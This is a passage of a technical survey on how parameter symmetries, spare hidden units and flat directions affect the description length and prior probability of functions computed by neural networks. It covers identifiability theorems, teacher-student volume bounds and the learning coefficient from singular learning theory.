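Minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability is the information content, which is at most wN − log₂(d₁!) − log₂(d₂!) − … bits.

Consider a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units, one output, no biases and 16 bits per weight. Its weights take 29.64 million bits, and subtracting about 17,500 bits for permutations of the hidden units gives a bound of 29.62 million. A training set of 60,000 yes-or-no labels contains at most 60,000 bits, so the bound does not rule out that the network has memorised every label.

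Widening the network makes the bound worse. With L layers of width d, the first term grows in proportion to wLd², while the saving grows only in proportion to Ld·log d. At a width of 16,384, the same network has a bound of 4.5 billion bits. Bernstein and Yue conclude that permutations do not seem to account for generalisation in very large networks, though they do not rule out symmetries that are harder to count. The argument is also weak because it considers only one fitting weight setting and its reorderings, ignoring every other setting that fits.

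Deng and colleagues give a more refined count that includes rescaling. They fix a limit B on the size of each weight and a tolerance ε. The covering number is the length of the shortest list of functions such that every function the network can compute under this limit lies within ε, at every input, of one on the list. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits Alice needs to name a function by its position on the list.

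For a ReLU network with S weights and biases, the usual argument puts a grid on all S of them and gives a bound proportional to ε^(−S). Deng and colleagues use rescaling to fix one weight for each hidden unit, which removes H dimensions if there are H hidden units. They also divide by G, the number of ways to reorder the units. The covering number is then at most

(C/G)·ε^(−(S − H))

where C depends on the architecture, the size of the inputs and B, but not on ε. In a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, G is 128! ≈ 3.86 × 10²¹⁵, which saves 716 bits. At ε = 0.01, rescaling divides the count by a further 10²⁵⁶, which saves 850.

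How much these savings matter depends on the shape of the network. With one input, the 128-unit network has 385 weights and biases, and rescaling removes a third of the dimensions. With 784 inputs, it has 100,609, and rescaling removes about 0.13%. In a deep network of constant width W, rescaling removes about 1/(W + 1) of the dimensions, so both savings are small in wide networks.

Deng and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that S − H is the correct exponent, so no cleverer use of symmetry could reduce it. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that the division by G is also sharp. For deeper networks, they prove this only by assuming that almost every function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. Whether that assumption holds is an open question.

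A covering number describes the whole set of functions a network can compute. Alice's list gives every function in that set a code of the same length, whereas minus-log volume gives some functions much shorter codes than others.

### Equal copies favour no function

Suppose a symmetry gives every function G copies of each of its weight settings, and the prior gives all the copies the same probability. The sum that defines P(f) then consists of groups of G equal terms. If Q(f) is the same sum with only one setting from each group,

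−log₂ P(f) = −log₂ Q(f) − log₂ G

The last term is the same for every function, so it shortens every code equally and cannot make one function simpler than another. In a two-part message, Alice's total falls by log₂ G bits for every hypothesis, so the same hypothesis still has the shortest total.

Suppose Alice draws a network from a prior that treats all hidden units alike, then sorts the units by their biases. Sorting does not change the function, so each function has the same probability whether she draws from all weight settings or only from sorted ones. The 1,024! permuted copies therefore do not affect which functions are probable.

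Unequal counts can change which function Alice chooses. In the network with 81 weight settings, she chose the function 0 over 2x for her five labels because more settings compute 0. With equal counts she would have chosen 2x, as she did when she sent whole weight settings.

The size of G still matters when Alice compares her message with a different kind of message, such as the labels sent without any network or a file that lists the weights in arbitrary order.

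A symmetry may not always produce distinct copies. Two units have two orderings and four sign patterns, but these eight combinations give only four distinct settings for 2x. Swapping (1, 1) with (1, 1) changes nothing, and swapping (1, 1) with (−1, −1) gives the same result as flipping the signs in both units. Such coincidences have probability zero when real-valued weights are drawn from a smooth prior, but they matter on a coarse grid.

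The other qualification is that rescaling and other continuous symmetries give functions the same number of free directions, but the prior can put more probability along those directions for some functions than for others. Consider a ReLU unit a·max(0, bx) with b positive, whose slope for positive x is ab. If a and b come from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a slope near 0.1 is about 21 times as likely as a slope near 2, which makes its code 4.4 bits shorter. For a single weight with the same prior, the difference would be only 2.9 bits. Rescaling therefore adds to the preference for small slopes under this common kind of prior.

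### When the list is complete

If a network had other equivalences that held only for certain functions, those functions would have an advantage that the argument about equal copies does not cover. Mathematicians have therefore asked when the known symmetries account for every pair of equivalent weight settings.

For tanh networks, these symmetries are largely known. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips, provided that no smaller network computes that function. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended this to networks of any depth if no weight or bias is zero, no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and the ratios between certain weights are not simple fractions. Almost every weight setting meets these conditions. The result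 can fail without them. For example, if two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so many pairs of outgoing weights give the same function. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proves that under conditions like those in the 1993 paper, the function also determines the number of layers and units.

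Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, study the same question for a wider family of S-shaped activation functions. Their later paper, *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, describes all the networks that compute a given function, for a class of activation functions that includes tanh and with no exceptions for special weights. Besides permutations and sign flips, the description includes equivalences that arise when several units combine to cancel or replace others.

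ReLU networks are more difficult. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear formula in each. A first-layer unit switches on at a flat boundary, whose position determines the unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign. The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, and the bend depends on the weight between the two units. Zhao and colleagues report a 2020 proof by David Rolnick and Konrad Kording that these boundaries determine all the weights up to permutation and positive rescaling. The proof assumes that the linear formula changes at every boundary. It also assumes that the relevant boundaries meet, because two boundaries that never cross give no information about the weight between their units.

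In 2023, Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick studied what happens when such conditions fail. They described several ways a ReLU network can have hidden symmetries, which are equivalences that neither permutation nor rescaling produces. For example, a single unit max(0, ax + b) computes the zero function at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. They proved that networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input have a region of weight settings, with positive volume, that contains no hidden symmetries. In their experiments, the probability that a random network had no hidden symmetries rose with the widths of the input and the layers, and fell with depth.

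For networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a complete description, on the condition that the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. They leave aside a thin set of weight settings with accidental alignments. Every other setting has equivalents beyond permutation and rescaling exactly when at least one of the following holds:

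- Some unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. It never switches on, so its weights have no effect.
- Some unit in that layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always on and computes a linear formula, so Alice can move part of its bias into the bias of the output.
- One first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, while all the other weights into the second layer, and all its biases, are negative.

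In the last case, the second layer's output doesn't change at the point where the first-layer unit switches on. Suppose u = max(0, x + 1) and v = max(0, 2u − 4). The first unit switches on at x = −1, but v stays at zero until x = 1. The pair u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, 2u − 2) gives the same v for every x. Alice can keep lowering the first bias until u switches on at x = 1, adjusting the second bias to match, which gives her one extra free direction.

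The test depends only on signs, so it can also be used to estimate how common the exceptions are. If all sign patterns are equally likely and each hidden layer has 10 units, a given second-layer unit has 11 signs, which are all alike with probability 1/1,024. About 1% of weight settings then have equivalents that the standard symmetries miss. With two units in the first hidden layer and 10 in the second, the figure is 94%, so these extra equivalents are much more likely when layers are narrow.

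Gegenfurtner and colleagues also derive a fast algorithm that decides whether two weight settings of such a network compute the same function, which is a first step towards letting Bob use these equivalences in bits-back coding. These results do not yet extend to deeper networks. With three hidden layers, there are weight settings where the function computed by each pair of neighbouring layers determines that pair's weights up to the standard symmetries, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine all the weights this way. Checking two layers at a time can therefore miss equivalences.

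Deng and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network, any rule for changing the weights that is smooth in a technical sense and preserves the function at every weight setting must be a fixed permutation combined with positive rescalings. The hidden symmetries exist only at particular weight settings, so they cannot be part of such a rule, and, unlike permutations, they can give one function a shorter code than another.

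## Spare units and functions that need fewer of them

A hidden unit is spare if the network could compute the same function without it. Permutations and sign flips rarely give one function more weight settings than another, but spare units do. In the network with 81 weight settings, for example, x had five times as many settings as 2x. In a large network, spare units can shorten the code for some functions much more than for others.

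### How a unit becomes spare

Consider a tanh network with one hidden layer and an output bias s:

f(x) = s + a₁tanh(b₁·x + c₁) + … + aₖtanh(bₖ·x + cₖ)

A unit in this network is spare in any of four situations:

- Its outgoing weight a is zero. Its incoming weights b and bias c can then take any values.
- Its incoming weights are all zero. The unit adds the constant a·tanh(c) at every input, and Alice can move that constant into the output bias.
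- It has the same incoming weights and bias as another unit. Only the sum of the two outgoing weights matters, so Alice can split that sum in any proportion.
- Its incoming weights and bias are those of another unit with all the signs reversed. A sign flip makes the two units identical, so only the difference of the outgoing weights matters.

A weight setting is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds, and irreducible otherwise. Sussmann's 1992 paper, which proved the uniqueness result for tanh networks, also showed that a setting is reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden units can compute the same function.

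Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, gives a procedure that removes spare units one at a time. Suppose a network with one input and five hidden units computes

1 + 2tanh(x + 1) + 3tanh(−x − 1) + 4tanh(0.5) + 0·tanh(5x − 2) + tanh(2x)

The procedure simplifies it as follows:

1. The unit tanh(5x − 2) has an outgoing weight of zero, so it goes.
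2. The term 4tanh(0.5) is about 1.85 for every x, so it goes into the output bias, which becomes 2.85.
3. The term 3tanh(−x − 1) equals −3tanh(x + 1), so it merges with 2tanh(x + 1) to give −tanh(x + 1).

The result is 2.85 − tanh(x + 1) + tanh(2x), which needs two units. A merger can leave a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, so the procedure repeats its checks until no unit is spare. It then flips signs to make the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the units. Any two equivalent settings end up as the same list of numbers, so Alice and Bob can test equivalence even when some units are spare.

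This test works because an irreducible setting is unique up to reordering and sign flips. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) give an elementary proof in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*. The result holds even if two networks are only known to agree on a small open region of inputs, because tanh is smooth enough that agreement there forces agreement everywhere. A function that needs all n units of a network therefore has exactly n! × 2ⁿ settings, or 48 when n is three. Bioli and colleagues also prove that functions needing all n units form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the network has weights and biases, so such a function has no free directions.

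Other nonlinear functions behave less neatly. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue the ways in which groups of units can cancel out or stand in for each other. A pair of ReLU units can compute a linear function, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. It follows that

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, −x − 1) = x − (x + 1) = −1

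so these four units together add only a constant, though none of them has a zero weight and no two have the same incoming weight and bias. Theiss and colleagues also point out that the smallest network for a function need not be unique, even up to reordering and rescaling. For instance, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) equals 1 + max(0, −x) − max(0, 1 − x) for every x.

### Counting the equivalent settings

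When a wide network computes a function that a narrower one could compute, the weight settings that produce that function fall into many separate families. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) counts these families for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a smooth nonlinear activation function.

Suppose a function needs r units and the network has m. We can sort the m units into groups that share the same incoming weights. Each of the r needed units must have its own group, whose outgoing weights add up to that unit's outgoing weight. Any other group can have any incoming weights, as long as its outgoing weights add up to zero. Each way of assigning units to groups gives one flat subspace of equivalent settings (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

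Şimşek and colleagues call the number of subspaces T(r, m). For a function that needs two units in a network with three, T(2, 3) is 12. In six of these subspaces, the spare unit has an outgoing weight of zero. There are six because the spare unit can be in any of three positions and the needed units can be in either order. In the other six, the spare unit duplicates a needed one. Either needed unit can be duplicated, and the two copies can occupy any of three pairs of positions. For a function that needs three units in a network with four, T(3, 4) is 60, of which 24 subspaces have a zero outgoing weight and 36 have a duplicate.

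The count leaves out the extra weight settings that come from sign flips in tanh networks and rescaling in ReLU networks. For a class of smooth activation functions that excludes tanh, Şimşek and colleagues prove that these subspaces contain every weight setting that computes the target function at all inputs.

A single spare unit also connects the permuted copies of a network through weight settings that compute the same function. To exchange a needed unit with a spare one, we first move the spare unit's incoming weights until they match those of the needed unit. This doesn't change the function as long as the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero. We then gradually shift the outgoing weight from the needed unit to the spare one, keeping the sum constant. The unit that was needed is now spare, and its incoming weights can move anywhere. Without a spare unit, the permuted copies of an irreducible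 tanh network are isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that when at least half the units of a tanh network are spare, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two weight settings that compute the same function.

Şimşek and colleagues also looked at which of these subspaces training reaches. They generated data with a network of four hidden units, then trained 50 networks with ten hidden units each on that data. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Together, they had 300 more hidden units than they needed. Only 34 of these surplus units had an outgoing weight of zero, and another 54 belonged to pairs whose outgoing weights cancelled. The rest were copies of needed units or members of larger groups that cancelled.

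### Three units out of a hundred

The number of bits that spare units save depends on how many weights they leave free. For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 tanh units without biases and one output has 1,000 incoming and 100 outgoing weights. If each weight has 16 equally likely values, including zero, a weight vector takes 1,100 × 4 = 4,400 bits.

Suppose Alice's network computes a function that needs only three units. The simplest way for a random network to compute it is to have the right weights in three units and outgoing weights of zero in the other 97. This fixes 3 × 11 = 33 weights in the needed units and 97 in the others, a total of 130 weights, or 520 bits. The three needed units can be any of the 100, in any order, which gives 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 arrangements and saves log₂ 970,200 ≈ 19.9 bits. The minus-log volume is therefore about 500 bits, roughly a ninth of the bits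 needed to write out the weight vector. Sign flips can save up to three more bits, depending on whether the grid contains the negative of each weight.

The 970 incoming weights of the spare units account for 3,880 of the 3,900 bits saved. Alice can recover those bits with bits-back coding, because Bob can tell from the zero outgoing weights which 970 weights carry bits of another file.

This calculation ignores duplicates and cancelling groups, although nearly all the subspaces in the count by Şimşek and colleagues involve them. Their formula gives a total, T(3, 100), of about 10¹²⁰ subspaces, and in only 970,200 of these does every spare unit have an outgoing weight of zero. Including the others would raise the probability of the function by less than one part in a million, because they have fewer free weights. Switching off a unit fixes one weight and leaves ten free, whereas copying another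 unit fixes ten and leaves one free. If all 97 spare units are switched off, 970 weights are free, but if all of them copy needed units, only 97 are. In a layer where each unit has more outgoing than incoming weights, copies would be more common than switched-off units.

The uniqueness theorem also implies that no other kind of setting computes the function, so 500 bits is close to the exact value, not just an upper limit. This assumes that "the same function" means the same output at every input. If Alice and Bob compare networks only on a finite list of inputs, more settings may qualify, which could make the code shorter but not longer.

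By the same calculation, a function that needs k units takes 400 + 40k bits, less the saving for the choice of units. Each needed unit adds 40 bits because its ten incoming weights are no longer free. The function that is zero everywhere needs no units and takes 400 bits.

### A shorter code for the same function

Those 400 bits show a weakness of the uniform prior. Every spare unit needs its own zero, which takes four bits, so the 97 spare units add 388 bits to a message about a network with three working units.

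Alice can use far fewer bits if she sends the narrow network directly. The number of units, from 0 to 100, takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, and the 33 weights take 132, for a total of about 139 bits. If she and Bob also agree to ignore the order of the three units, she saves log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, leaving about 136.

Changing the prior on the weights achieves part of this. Suppose each outgoing weight is zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes one of the 16 values at random, zero included. Zero then has probability 17/32, so each zero takes 0.91 bits instead of four, and each nonzero outgoing weight takes five. The function with three units takes 97 × 0.91 bits for the zeros, 15 for the three nonzero outgoing weights and 120 for the incoming weights of those units. Subtracting 19.9 for the choice of units gives about 204 bits.

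| Units needed | Uniform prior | Outgoing weights often zero | Narrow network sent directly, ignoring order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 bits | 91 bits | 7 bits |
| 3 | 500 bits | 204 bits | 136 bits |
| 10 | 734 bits | 466 bits | 425 bits |
| 50 | 2,089 bits | 1,985 bits | 1,992 bits |
| 100 | 3,875 bits | 3,975 bits | 3,882 bits |

All three codes give shorter messages to functions that need fewer units. The message lengths differ most for functions that need very few units, and the uniform prior gives slightly shorter messages than the other two for functions that need every unit. The 500-bit description length of the function with three units therefore depends on the prior. A prior that makes spare units more likely describes the same function in fewer than 250 bits.

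### Random weights and narrow teachers

In networks with several hidden layers, how much switching off spare units adds to the minus-log volume depends on the architecture. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove upper bounds on the minus-log volume for networks of any depth. They consider a narrow teacher network, which assigns one of two labels to every input, and a wider student network of the same depth with random weights. The volume is the probability that the student gives every input the same label as the teacher.

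They make three main assumptions. Each weight and bias of the student is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. The teacher's weights come from the same Q values. The nonlinear function σ satisfies σ(0) = 0, which is true of tanh and ReLU. If layer l has d(l) units in the student and d\*(l) in the teacher, with the same inputs for both, then

−log₂ P(f) ≤ log₂ Q × the sum over layers of [d\*(l)·d(l−1) + d\*(l)]

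The proof counts one way for the student to copy the teacher. In each layer, d\*(l) of the student's units copy the teacher's units. Each of these must have the right bias, the right weights from the corresponding units in the layer below, and zero weights from all the spare units there. The weights into spare units can take any value. The bound contains the student's width multiplied by the teacher's width, because the weight from each spare unit to each copying unit in the next layer must be zero.

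Buzaglo and colleagues get a smaller bound for networks in which every unit also has a scale, a single number that multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs. Common training techniques such as batch normalisation add numbers of this kind. A unit with a scale and bias of zero always outputs zero, however many units there are in the next layer. The bound becomes

−log₂ P(f) ≤ log₂ Q × the sum over layers of [d\*(l)·d\*(l−1) + 2d(l)]

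Here the student's width adds to the teacher's size instead of multiplying it.

The table shows how the bounds grow with the width of the student, for networks with 100 inputs, two hidden layers, one output and 16 possible values per weight. The teacher has 10 units in each hidden layer and takes 4,524 bits to write down.

| Units per hidden layer in the student | All the student's weights and biases | Bound without scales | Bound with scales |
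|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81,204 bits | 8,484 bits | 6,048 bits |
| 1,000 | 4.4 million bits | 48,084 bits | 20,448 bits |
| 10,000 | 404 million bits | 444,084 bits | 164,448 bits |

Adding one unit to each hidden layer raises the minus-log volume bound by 44 bits without scales and 16 bits with them. The full weight vector grows much faster, so Alice saves a larger share of it as width increases. But the bound for the same teacher keeps rising, and at a width of 10,000 it is about 36 times the teacher's length even with scales. The bounds could be somewhat lower, since the proof doesn't count the different positions the needed units can occupy.

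Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that other codes can remove the dependence on the student's width. A code that gives the widths first, then the weights of a network with those widths, has a length close to the teacher's own. A code that lists only the non-zero weights also avoids the dependence, but it must include each one's position. These positions can add more bits than the spare units would, so the uniform prior with scales can give a shorter description when the student is only moderately wide.

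The bounds apply only if a narrow teacher exists. Nobody knows how large the teacher would have to be for a real task, because no network has yet labelled a real dataset without error. Narrowness also restricts what a fully connected teacher can compute. If its first hidden layer has 3 units and there are 10 inputs, its output depends on only 3 linear combinations of the inputs. This matters less for convolutional networks, for which Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar bounds with the number of filters in place of the number of units. A colour image has only three input channels, so even a narrow teacher can have more filters than input channels.

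The bounds are upper limits on the minus-log volume, so they show that functions with narrow teachers are relatively probable, but not that other functions are improbable. The uniqueness theorem shows both for the network with 100 tanh units, but no available theorem does so for all the architectures that the bounds cover.

### Padding and random formulas

Buzaglo and colleagues explain the general principle with a toy example. Suppose Alice draws 1,000 random bits and Bob reads them as a program that stops at the first "END" marker. If a program takes 50 bits including the marker, the other 950 bits can be anything, so a random string produces this program with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The function it computes therefore has a minus-log volume of at most 50 bits, even though every string is 1,000 bits long. The bound would be the same if Alice drew 10,000 bits.

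If each string ends at its marker, with no padding, and all valid strings up to 1,000 bits long are equally likely, short programs have no advantage over long ones. One function is then more likely than another only if it has more programs. The advantage of short programs in the first version comes entirely from the unused bits. A neural network has no single marker that makes Bob ignore all the remaining units, so it needs a zero for each of them, and the description gets longer as the network gets wider.

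Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, describes another system in which the cost of unused parts does not increase with size. It consists of random formulas built from AND and OR. To draw one, choose a binary tree with m branching points uniformly at random. Label each branching point AND or OR with equal probability, and label each leaf with one of n yes-or-no variables or its negation. The complexity L of a logical function is the smallest number of branching points in any tree that computes it. Berchenko uses a 1997 theorem by Hanno Lefmann and Petr Savický, which implies that a large random tree computes f with probability at least

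(1/4) × (1/(8n))^L

Taking logarithms, the minus-log volume of f is at most 2 + L·log₂(8n) bits. The size m of the tree does not appear.

With 10 variables and trees of 1,000 branching points, sending one specific tree takes about 7,300 bits. Sending a function that a tree with 10 branching points can compute takes at most 2 + 10 × 6.32 ≈ 65 bits. With trees of a million branching points, sending one specific tree would take about a thousand times as many bits, but sending the function would still take at most about 65.

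A large tree can compute a small function because a few leaves can neutralise a branch of any size. For any formula T, x AND ((NOT x) AND T) is false, so

g OR (x AND ((NOT x) AND T)) = g

Here x and NOT x serve as the "END" marker. Large random trees are also often lopsided, which makes such arrangements common. In about half of them, one of the two top branches is a single leaf.

Berchenko concludes that simplicity bias is nearly unavoidable when a function is built from random parts instead of drawn uniformly from all functions. The strings without padding suggest a qualification, since the strength of the bias depends on how much room a description leaves for unused parts. The theorem is also about logical formulas, and his arguments about neural networks do not count spare units. For very wide networks, he relies on the sum of many random contributions behaving like a Gaussian process,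 a kind of smooth random function. For deep networks, he shows that many random layers in a row can drive every input towards the same output.

However, one of his examples of a deep network resembles an unused part. In a ReLU network without biases, a unit whose incoming weights are all negative outputs zero, because the units below it never output anything negative. If a whole layer consists of such units, the network computes the zero function, and the weights in all the other layers can take any value. With two units per layer, each layer has at least a 1 in 16 chance of this, so a network of 50 such layers computes the zero function with at least 96% probability. With 10 units per layer, the corresponding chance per layer is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so this effect is limited to very narrow or extremely deep networks.

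Both papers use these probabilities to study learning by guessing, in which a computer draws random functions until one fits the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that, for a target function f, the average number of guesses is at most about 1/P(f), which is also the number of shared random draws Alice needs to find f.

### When zeros are rare

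The counts so far depend on how often a weight is exactly zero. With 16 values per weight, a random network with 100 units has about six outgoing weights equal to zero, and 99.8% of all weight settings are reducible. With 65,536 values per weight (16 bits), only about 0.15% of settings have a zero outgoing weight. The function with three units would then take 130 × 16 − 20 = 2,060 bits instead of 500, because each of the 130 fixed weights, 97 of which are zeros, takes 16 bits instead of 4. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, an exact zero has probability zero, and so does every function that leaves a unit spare.

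The number of bits needed to describe the 97 zeros grows with the precision of the weights only because the sender and receiver require exactly equal outputs. An outgoing weight of 0.0001 would rarely change an output noticeably. Buzaglo and colleagues relax this requirement for networks with one hidden layer and real-valued weights. They use leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and require the student to agree with the teacher only on the labels of the training examples.

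The requirement is easier to meet if the examples lie well away from the boundaries where the teacher's units or its final label change. Buzaglo and colleagues measure these distances by two angles, α for the hidden units and β, which must be larger, for the output. The student then labels every training example correctly if the incoming weights of its needed units point within an angle α of the teacher's and its outgoing weights point within an angle γ of the right direction, where cos γ = cos β / cos α. The main terms in their bound are

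d\*·d₀·log₂(1/sin α) + d·log₂(1/sin γ)

where d₀ is the number of inputs, d\* the teacher's width and d the student's width. This has the same form as the count on a grid, with the logarithms of the sines in place of the four bits per weight. If α is 0.1 radians and β is 0.2, each incoming weight of a needed unit takes about 3.3 bits and each outgoing weight of the student takes about 2.5, however precisely the computer stores them.

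The bound is weak when the angles are small. When Buzaglo and colleagues drew inputs from a Gaussian distribution, some examples lay so close to a boundary that the margins were near the limit of numerical precision, and the bound was no better than the one for a grid. They also tested whether Gaussian weights favour sparse solutions in a simpler, linear model where each coefficient is a product of several weights. The true solution had a single non-zero coefficient. With products of two or three weights, random solutions that fit the data predicted hardly better than with one weight per coefficient, and they improved clearly only with longer products. A smooth prior therefore does not automatically favour sparse functions, even though a uniform prior on a coarse grid does.

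## Flat directions and the learning coefficient

When weights are real numbers, a particular function usually has probability zero. Take a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, and a uniform prior on w between −1 and 1. A random draw has probability zero of giving a slope of exactly 0.3, so the minus-log volume of the function 0.3x is infinite. Alice and Bob therefore need a tolerance. If Bob accepts any slope whose squared error is at most ε, the acceptable slopes form an interval of length 2√ε out of a total length of 2. The minus-log volume is then ½ log₂(1/ε), which is 5 bits at ε = 1/1024 and grows by half a bit each time they halve ε.

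The same definition works for any network. Let K(w) measure how much the network with weights w differs from the target function, for example as the average squared difference between their outputs. V(ε) is the prior probability that K(w) is at most ε, and −log₂ V(ε) is the minus-log volume at tolerance ε. No value of ε is the natural choice, so much of the theory concerns how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

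### Flat minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used this idea to measure the complexity of trained networks. They looked for flat minima, which are wide regions of weight space where the loss stays low and nearly constant. Alice can round the weights coarsely in such a region, so she needs few bits to send them.

Later researchers often measured flatness by curvature. If K(w) = h·w² for a single weight, the acceptable values make up a share √(ε/h) of the range, so a curvature four times as large costs Alice one more bit. For d weights, with positive curvature in every direction,

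V(ε) ≈ c·ε^(d/2)

where c is proportional to 1/√(det H). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its determinant is the product of the curvatures. Halving ε costs d/2 bits whatever the function is, and flatness affects only c.

This formula fails for neural networks. If the weights can move in even one direction without changing the function, the determinant is zero and c is infinite. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier measures of flatness based on log det H for this reason. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit can also change the curvatures without changing the function.

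### The volume law

Two weights are enough to show what happens when curvature vanishes. Suppose a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval [−1, 1]. If K = a² + b², the settings with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε, which covers πε/4 of the square of possible settings. At ε = 1/1024, the minus-log volume is 10.3 bits.

Now suppose K = (ab)², and write δ for √ε. A setting is acceptable if |ab| is at most δ. When |a| is below δ, any b will do. For larger |a|, b has to lie within δ/|a| of zero. Adding up these strips gives a share of

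δ(1 + ln(1/δ))

At ε = 1/1024, δ is 1/32 and the acceptable region covers 14% of the square, which gives a minus-log volume of 2.8 bits. The region is a cross whose arms run along both axes to the edges of the square.

The table adds a case in which b has no effect and another, K = a²b⁴, which Lau and colleagues use as an example.

| | a² + b² | a² (b is free) | (ab)² | a²b⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
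| Bits at ε = 2⁻¹⁰ | 10.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Bits at ε = 2⁻²⁰ | 20.3 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Bits at ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ | 40.3 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All four cases follow one law, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe brought into the theory of learning. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. With m = 1, each halving of ε adds λ bits to the minus-log volume. Without degeneracy, λ is d/2, which gives the formula from the previous subsection. Watanabe's theory of models with degeneracy is called singular learning theory.

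The law holds whenever K is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. The proof uses Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem that a change of variables can turn K, near any of its zeros, into a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·… times a factor that doesn't affect λ or m. The change of variables also scales volume by u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)·…. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all the variables and all the zeros, and m is the largest number of variables that reach this value at the same point.

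(ab)² needs no change of variables. Both a and b have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give 1/2, and therefore λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a²b⁴ the two values are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. For a² + b², we can set b = ua, which turns K into a²(1 + u²) and the area element da·db into |a|·da·du. Then a has k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1.

For a single tanh unit, a·tanh(bx), λ depends on the target function. If the target is the zero function, K is close to a constant times (ab)² when a and b are small, so λ is 1/2. If the target is 2tanh(3x) and the inputs include at least two different nonzero distances from zero, only the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) compute it, and K grows quadratically in every direction away from each. λ is then 1, so each halving of the tolerance adds one bit to the description length, compared with half a bit for the zero function.

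Spare units have the same effect in larger networks. The function that needs three of 100 tanh units fixes 130 of that network's 1,100 weights. When the function only has to be matched within a tolerance, each fixed weight contributes at most 1/2 to λ, so λ is at most 65. The actual value is lower because K grows more slowly near settings where the incoming weights of spare units are also zero. A function that needs all 100 units has a λ of 550.

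### A code with a shrinking tolerance

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, build the volume law into a two-part message. Alice has n examples, drawn independently from a distribution q that the network can represent exactly. She wants to send them to Bob, who knows the architecture. The code works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a tolerance ε and draw up the same finite list of distributions. Every distribution that the network can represent lies within ε of one on the list, measured by relative entropy.
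2. They give each distribution on the list a codeword of −log₂ V bits. V is the share of weight space whose networks lie within ε of that distribution.
3. Alice finds the distribution that fits her examples best, among all those the network can represent, and replaces it with the nearest one on the list.
4. She sends the codeword for that distribution, then the examples in a code built on it.

Urdshals and colleagues measure the code by its redundancy, the number of extra bits it uses compared with a code built on q itself. The codeword adds −log₂ V bits, and the mismatch between q and the distribution Alice chose slightly lengthens the description of each example.

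The best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Even the best-fitting distribution differs from q by an amount of order 1/n, because n examples do not determine q exactly. A much smaller tolerance lengthens the codeword by λ bits per halving and saves almost nothing on the examples. If Alice instead makes the tolerance g times larger, the codeword becomes λ log₂ g bits shorter, but the mismatch grows in proportion to g. With ε proportional to 1/n, the mismatch stays bounded, and the volume law gives the length of the codeword. The redundancy is

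λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that stays bounded as n grows. For a model without degeneracy, this is the classical result (d/2) log n.

The theorem shows only that the code exists. Nobody could use it on a real network, because Alice and Bob would have to know the volume around every distribution on their list. The codeword lengths are also approximate, because the regions around neighbouring distributions overlap and their shares can add up to more than 1. Urdshals and colleagues argue that a careful choice of the list keeps this error small.

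A more serious problem is that language is not a sequence of independent examples. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each context window of text as one example, which roughly matches how pretraining feeds in data. They acknowledge that their theory does not yet explain the capabilities a model gains from later fine-tuning.

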